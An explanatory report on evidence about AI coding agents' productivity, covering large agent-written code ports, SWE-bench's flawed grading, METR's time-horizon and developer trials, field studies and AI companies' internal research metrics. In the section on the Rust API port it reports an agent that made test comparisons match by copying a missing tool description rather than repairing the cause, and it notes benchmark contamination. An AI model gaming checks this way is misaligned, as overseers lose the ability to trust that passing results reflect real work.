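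The 98% and the 25% could both be true even if the tests were sound. If a request depends on 69 behaviours and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, all will be right about 25% of the time (0.98^69 ≈ 0.25). A small difference in a very common type of request could have the same effect. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean that the customer's request failed.

The engineers stopped relying on the tests and checked the new version against the old system instead. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran Claude once, replayed its output through the new version, and compared how the two versions prepared the request and delivered the reply. Agents traced each difference and proposed a fix, and engineers reviewed every change. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT,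 describes a fix that an engineer rejected. An agent had made the results match by copying a missing tool description into the files, which removed the difference without repairing its cause.

Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version in September. The company reports about 70% less processor use and over 80% less memory use, though menow.fr points out that the processor figure covers a single region. The core took about a week to write and months to check and correct.

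Sumner avoided the problem of weakened checks because Bun's tests could stay in their original language, but Browne's project also required porting the Go compiler's tests to Rust. A perfect score on ported tests is only as reliable as the porting, so the comparison on 120 real projects is better evidence for tsc-rs.

### An existing program as the definition of correct

In all these projects, the new program was meant to do what an older one already did. Hejlsberg says this is why Microsoft ported the TypeScript compiler to Go instead of redesigning it. A compiler written from scratch would have reported different errors in some situations, and in his view that would effectively have been a different language.

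The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, used the same condition in a smaller project with much closer human direction. They ported to Rust the parts of its JavaScript engine that read and translate code. The lead developer, whom Willison quotes, chose the order of work, decided what the code should look like as it was written, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. He would have expected it to take several months by hand. Bun's agents produced far more code per day.

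Agents built a web browser for Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, without a single reference program to match. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Brian Buntz, 2026) reports the company's claim that the agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of code in six days. The browser could display Google's home page but had many bugs. The agents also relied on existing components, including parts of the open-source browser engine Servo, so saying they built it "from scratch" overstates what they did. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said the design could never support a real browser engine.

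Browsers still have published standards that define much of their behaviour, but most new software starts with a less complete specification. Suppose a hospital wants a program to plan nurses' shifts. The nurses, the managers and the payroll office may want different things, and they may discover what they want only after using a first version. Agents could write that version quickly, but no one could write a million checks for it, because nobody yet knows the right answers. With a port, earlier developers and users have already worked out what the program should do, often over years.

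### What case reports leave out

Developers rarely publish detailed accounts of failed projects, so a collection of success stories can't give a success rate. If ten ports succeeded, the rate could be 10 in 12 or 10 in 1,000, depending on how many others people abandoned. Browne's earlier attempt was a large failure, and if he had given up after the first $400,000 worth of model use, there might have been no widely read account of a port.

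The reported costs are also incomplete. The $165,000 for Bun and the $24,047 for tsc-rs are what a customer would have paid for the tokens at API prices. The developers did not necessarily pay that much, and Sumner works for the company that sells the model. The figures also exclude human supervision and the years of work that went into the original programs and their tests. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and afterwards, but he gives no total for his hours or for his colleagues' work after the merge.

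Most of these accounts also come from people with a reason to make the results look good. Anthropic sells Claude, and Cursor sells a tool for working with agents. Anyone can inspect the published code and run the tests, which makes it hard to fake a success. Checking how long people would have needed is much harder, since no second team did the same job without AI.

### SWE-bench: real repairs with automatic grading

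Benchmarks avoid the problem of unpublished failures because researchers fix the tasks in advance and count every attempt. The best-known coding benchmark is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 tasks from twelve public Python projects. Each task began as a real report of a fault or a missing feature, which a developer later resolved by changing the code and its tests.

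The model receives the report and the project as it was before the developer's change, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. The scorer then runs tests that failed before the developer's change and passed after it, to check whether the edit solves the problem, and tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the edit broke anything else. The edit must pass all of them, and the model does not see the tests for the fix beforehand.

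In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Some of the tasks were unclear or unfairly graded, so in 2024 OpenAI paid developers to screen them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By the end of 2025 the best scores on that set had passed 80%.

OpenAI then audited it again. In February 2026 it reported on 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and a higher score requires passing some of the faulty tests. For example, a test might reject a correct solution because it expects a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that had memorized the developer's original change could still produce that name. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some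 of the problems, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Tests can also be too lenient. They check whether code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to test, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the existing design and will be easy to change.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to solve the original problem.

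The maintainers were also strict with human-written changes, accepting only 68% of a sample that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

The rejected half of the work was not necessarily useless, because the models had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. The models were also released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But someone has to write the comments and read the revision, so a benchmark score can overstate how much time a model saves. Controlled studies of developers measure time savings more directly.

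### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score depends on how hard its tasks happen to be. METR therefore also measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, or estimates the time where it has no such measurement, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model it fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

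where t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3 hours.

The horizon measures difficulty in human working time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less time, and it doesn't work reliably for half a day on every task it is given. METR's tasks have clear goals and are mostly scored automatically, so they are more like a port than like the nurses' shift planner.

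METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a time horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, close to the limit the tasks can measure. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version take people eight hours or more. On the curve, if b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 80%. Across 31 eight-hour tasks, doubling the horizon therefore adds only about four successes, so a few lucky runs or faulty tasks could greatly change the estimated horizon. To measure stronger models properly, METR would need many more long tasks, and building and timing each one takes days of skilled work.

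The Bun port would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours of work. This is compatible with a horizon measured in hours because no agent had to complete the whole port in one attempt. The work consisted of 1,448 files to translate, thousands of compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files, and most of these were small jobs that could be checked separately. When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions.

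## Controlled and field studies of software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR compared developers' work with and without AI, a comparison that accounts of ports like Bun's lack. Sixteen developers did their normal work, with each task randomly assigned to allow AI or not. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them faster. The tools they used are now well out of date, so the 19% figure can't be applied to current ones. But the trial's method was unusually careful, and it is the best evidence that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

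### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

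They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

where the time includes any changes that a reviewer asked for. S came out at +0.19, with a confidence interval from +0.02 to +0.39. That is fair evidence of a slowdown for these developers, but its size is very uncertain. The plain averages differed by 34%. By the developers' own predictions, however, the coin had sent slightly harder tasks to the AI side, and METR's statistical model corrects for this.

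Because the developers defined the tasks before random assignment, they could not appear more productive by splitting a task in two or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work, so a study that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a large gain instead of a slowdown.

Screen recordings suggest that developers with access to AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the tool had little to add, and it lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting, and say their result is compatible with large speed-ups in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

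### When developers won't work without AI

METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, but developers' reluctance to give up the tools spoiled it. METR (2026) reported in February on the trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

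METR thinks the bias probably makes AI look less helpful than it was. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by half on the other four. The average saving is 23%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the experiment measures 5%.

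Other developers refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Some developers used several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long any one task took.

The first trial already had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended projects that were hard to package for the study.

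*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports an overall speed-up of about 6% in the second trial. The figure rises to about 20% after allowing for missing tasks and developers, under assumptions chosen to lean high. METR gives no corrected estimate. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

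### Feeling faster

Before the first trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it, when they had taken about 119. The slowdown was measured from times the developers logged themselves for each task, so their records were more accurate than their overall impression. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

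It isn't clear why the developers got this wrong. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easier may also seem quicker.

People now report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI and to produce between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour works six times as fast, but produces little value if the chart was not worth making.

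Participants estimated in retrospect that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. They were different people from the developers in that trial and did different work, so their estimate doesn't contradict the measured slowdown, but it is a reason for caution. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The error found in 2025 is not a reliable correction for the new answers, because it comes from 16 people using older tools.

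### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, avoided the problem of reluctant participants by studying a mid-sized software company where nobody had to give up AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer asks colleagues to review and merge into the shared code.

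The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Not all of the doubling need come from AI, since the company also changed in other ways. To separate the two, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their preferred model amounts to

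log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × adopted + γ × log(1 + earlier AI-written lines).

The developer term controls for lasting differences between people, and the month term controls for changes that affect everyone at once, such as a company-wide push to split work into smaller pieces. The coefficient β measures the jump when someone starts using AI, and γ measures the further rise as use accumulates. By April 2026 their combined effect was 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, or 1.46 times as many pull requests. The initial jump accounts for only about 12%.

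The 1.46 figure is also uncertain. Developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of the effect attributed to practice may be reverse causation. Two stricter methods, which never use earlier adopters as a comparison group, estimate the average gain from adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

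Developers with a target can also meet it without doing more work. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer worked only about one more day a month. Bug fixes increased more than new features, and the researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

The share of pull requests that coworkers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that quality held up. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as the company moved much of the work to automated review. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is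 hard to maintain.

He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because the company was close to ideal for AI. It was young and enthusiastic, had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. Most companies should expect less from the same tools, though better models could raise that upper bound.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study than He and colleagues', follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines GitHub's public records with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The study covers three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that a developer supervises in real time; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

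Developers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the busyness. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it in private. For each pair and each week, they calculated

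(adopter's output / adopter's earlier average) − (match's output / match's earlier average).

A commit is a saved bundle of related changes. If an adopter goes from 4 to 10 commits a week while the match goes from 5 to 6, the effect is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, or 130%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, while commits showed a lasting rise of 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits rose 109% after developers adopted supervised agents, far more than busyness alone seems to explain.

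The table gives the estimated increases in percent. The last column counts only work that the agents themselves submitted.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none possible |

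Adding up the columns gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. No single group of developers had the whole increase, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other figures from 2025. The percentages are also averages of individual developers' gains, not increases in the total. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%.

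Releases rose by 29% among people who started using Claude Code, but hardly rose among those who started using GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a simple model. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and people put no extra effort into the next stage, output there grows by a factor of

[θ G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

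Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the material it receives, and σ is how easily more material can stand in for human effort. With σ = 0.5, this is Amdahl's law. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With those values, unlimited input could raise the next stage's output by a factor of at most 1.59, compared with 4 under Amdahl's law.

Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, the model predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, 1.30 times as many commits and eventually 1.09 times as many releases. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. These parameters come from a few data points and a very simplified view of programming, so they are more an illustration of the bottleneck than a measurement of it. Supervised agents increased files, commits and pull requests more than the model predicts from the increase in lines of code alone, probably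 because the agents also help with the later stages.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. Apple's store received about 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's store and new extensions for the Chrome browser also increased. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions over their first three months did not increase. The researchers measured use by downloads on the two Google stores and by the number of ratings on Apple's, where they could not see downloads. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

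Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed because people's attention has not grown with the number of apps. The data can't separate these explanations.

### One bug fix, from keyboard to user

Suppose a calendar app moves everyone's appointments by an hour when the clocks change. A developer asks an agent for a fix, and the agent changes 60 lines in three files. The developer commits the change and opens a pull request. A colleague notices that the fix breaks all-day events, asks for a correction and then merges the new version. Users get the fix when they install the app's next release.

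METR would measure the time from when the developer began work until they had dealt with the colleague's comments, leaving out the colleague's time and everything after the merge. The study by He and colleagues would count the fix once, as a pull request, and then check whether the company merged or reversed it. Demirer and colleagues would count it at every stage up to the release, but their figures on app use would not include it because they cover only new apps and this one already exists.

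A developer can finish more tasks even if each one takes longer, because they can start another task while an agent works on the first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to merge than others of similar size by the same person in the same month, but the number of pull requests still doubled.

Review is the next place work can pile up. The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

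The small rise in releases may overstate the loss at that stage. A maintainer who publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule but include twice as many fixes in each version. Users would get more fixes, but the number of releases would not change.

The studies also cover different code and different people. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial used only large, old projects. Demirer and colleagues look only at people who took up a tool, whereas *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) covers programmers in general. It estimates that AI raised online code contributions by only 3.6%, even though AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. That average includes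 many people who use AI lightly or not at all.

### How much of this applies to AI research

AI researchers write a lot of ordinary software, such as tools for preparing data and tracking experiments, and the findings should apply best to this work. A short script for a single experiment is more like the newer projects, where AI helped most, than like METR's million-line projects. Software that a company builds for its own researchers also doesn't have to attract users in an app store.

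Research also involves delays that faster coding doesn't remove, however. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing an experiment, five days waiting for a model to train and one day studying the results. If AI halves the writing time, the cycle shrinks from eight days to seven. With enough spare chips, the researcher could run several experiments at once and gain more, but someone would still have to decide which were worth running. None of these studies measures whether AI helps researchers choose better experiments.

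There is little direct evidence from AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found traces of AI authorship in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covers. This figure leaves out AI use that leaves no trace, and the most valuable training code is usually private. Surveys of AI companies' staff cover work on private code, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that the developers METR studied got wrong.

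## What AI companies measure about their own research work

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, twice the share in March. The estimate is based on work that researchers gave to agents rather than on how productive anyone felt, which misled the developers in METR's first trial. But OpenAI chose the measure, has used an AI classifier for grading, and keeps the underlying sessions private. Figures from Anthropic and Google have similar limits.

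Most of these figures cover tasks that a person has specified. A few cover work where a person sets the goal and the agent finds a method, and even fewer cover the choice of goals.

### OpenAI's success rates

The 46% comes from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. On tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. The agent may take much more or less time than a person would.

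OpenAI also broke the rates down by kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October. The figures below for technical questions and practice environments come from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
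|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models practise or take tests | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI's broader categories show a similar split. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at reading and reporting, and worst at building or changing complicated systems. One likely reason is that a summary with one mistake is still mostly usable, while one wrong setting can stop a training run.

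An unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, and needs c hours to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent succeeds with probability p and a failed attempt leaves nothing usable, the expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T whenever c < pT. At a success rate of 25%, handing over a four-hour task pays off if briefing and checking take less than an hour. At 79%, they can take a little over three hours. The formula assumes that the check finds every failure, however, and TechRadar notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. A researcher who builds on such a mistake may lose more time than the agent saved.

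### How OpenAI judged success

*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from 6 September, describes how the company had graded agents' work until then. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are impossible to judge. The published success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The classifier can also be wrong about a case that looks clear, for instance when code runs properly at first but a fault turns up weeks later.

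The September and November success rates don't form a single trend. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. The November figures also include only tasks that agents completed without intervention. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had to step in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

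### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents between March and October, so the rise in success does not measure only how much the agents improved.

Suppose, for example, that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and code for running finished models (25%). If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If that share grows to three fifths, the overall rate is 57%, though the agents are no better at either job.

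Some of this may have happened at OpenAI. Its September report shows that agents' output on technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August. Of the kinds of work in the table, agents do best at these two, according to the November estimates. But the September report measured output in tokens, not the number of tasks. OpenAI also found that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex jobs, which would lower the success rate.

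Changes in delegation would have to be very large to explain the whole trend. In the two-job example, monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to about two fifths of them to raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%. The agents therefore probably improved between March and October, but by an unknown amount. OpenAI could measure the improvement by saving a set of real requests and giving the same set to each new model, as Anthropic does with its training-code test.

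### Lines of code, experiments and spending

The most widely quoted company figures measure how much code people and agents produce. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

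If an engineer's output in 2024 was 1 unit of code a day, it is now 8, of which Claude writes at least 6.4. At most 1 of those 6.4 units replaces code that people used to write, so at least 5.4 are code that would not have been written before. How much this extra code is worth depends on what it does.

Some of this work was clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the four years, as with the Bun port, are not time that the company saved.

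Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting lines of code. Each experiment uses scarce computing power, so researchers have a reason not to run worthless ones. In September OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026, and that August had the highest figure since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. More experiments also may not produce more findings, because people may choose them less carefully when they are easy to set up.

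Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day at API list prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000. List prices are not what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and EconoTimes reports that a switch to more expensive models may account for part of the increase. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that each researcher now has agents working for the equivalent of 5.7 human workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

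Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for less help than they used to. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had run into trouble, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This fits the 72% success rate on technical questions, and it reflects what people did rather than what they or a classifier thought of the agents.

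### What researchers say the agents are worth

OpenAI asked researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's headcount and how much of its computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

These answers imply a rough estimate of uplift. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply output per person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The answer about computing power gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Both calculations assume that output is proportional to the number of people or the amount of computing power, which is unlikely, because a team might lose its least productive members first or save computing power by dropping its weakest experiments.

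Anthropic got a much higher figure by asking a different question. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that with access to Claude Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains.

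People may also be thinking of their own output when they answer one question and their team's when they answer another. A researcher who writes and tests code four times faster may still have to wait for chips, or for colleagues to agree on a plan. Neither company ran an experiment in which it took the agents away from some teams for a month and compared the results. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that few researchers would volunteer.

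### Giving an agent a goal instead of a task

Anthropic has some evidence about work where people supply only the goal. It sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty, and the most difficult group contains problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of these, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction.

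Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks cannot be used to compare how capable the two companies' agents are. Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long a person would need, and an open-ended problem can take a person little time. The companies' staff also delegate different work, and the two AI judges may apply different standards.

In one of these sessions, Claude investigated why a routine software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally need two or three days. Claude chose the method, but the goal was unusually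 clear, since anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured tasks ran without any supervision. The 26% therefore belongs to the middle level of work, where people choose the goal and the model works out how to reach it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the index also depends on how well Claude can judge work done by Claude.

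### An open research problem with a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed all of the experiments themselves. The agents worked on a question from AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People will be in the weaker model's position if they one day have to train models more capable than themselves.

The floor in this test is the weak supervisor's own score. The ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. The result of any method is

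share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. With a floor of 60 points and a ceiling of 80, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

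The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working full-time for a week put in about 80, so the comparison doesn't show what the two researchers would have achieved in ten weeks. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, so a company could easily afford many more hours of their work.

The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. Agents that search for a high score for a long time can settle on methods that suit the particular models and data in the test, as may have happened in ASI-Arch's search for new layers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. For many research problems, no one can calculate a floor and ceiling for the score in advance, and turning a vague question into one where this is possible is often a large part of the work.

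### Choosing the next step

Much of the judgment in research consists of small decisions, such as whether to check the data or rerun an experiment with a different setting. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model tested saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

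Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the difference is fairly good evidence of improvement.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had erred, so the result isn't evidence that Claude has better judgment than they do. The judge also knew that the researcher's idea had failed but could not know how the model's would have worked out, which favours almost any alternative. To check for bias in the judge, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

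The two results make it possible to estimate how often researchers would have to be wrong before the model was the better guide. If a share q of all moments resemble the 129 and the rest resemble the 127, the model wins

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if q is above 0.68. Unless researchers go wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions, replacing their choices with the model's would make the research worse. Claude might still be useful as a source of second opinions, but only if researchers can tell when to listen to it, and the test did not measure that.

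### Who had the main ideas

Larger decisions are harder to test, so OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae's summary of the answers, staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. Models helped carry out the ideas.

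For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, the same group said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, credited people with all the ideas they named.

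A few researchers' recollections can't establish how much of an advance came from a machine. People may forget a suggestion from a tool more easily than one from a colleague, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea that developed over a long conversation. But the change between two models released about two months apart is notable, since companies report less progress in choosing and shaping ideas than in any other part of the work.

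OpenAI's researchers say the agents still lack research taste. They also complain of "AI slop", poor output that they have to inspect closely before building on it at larger scale. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

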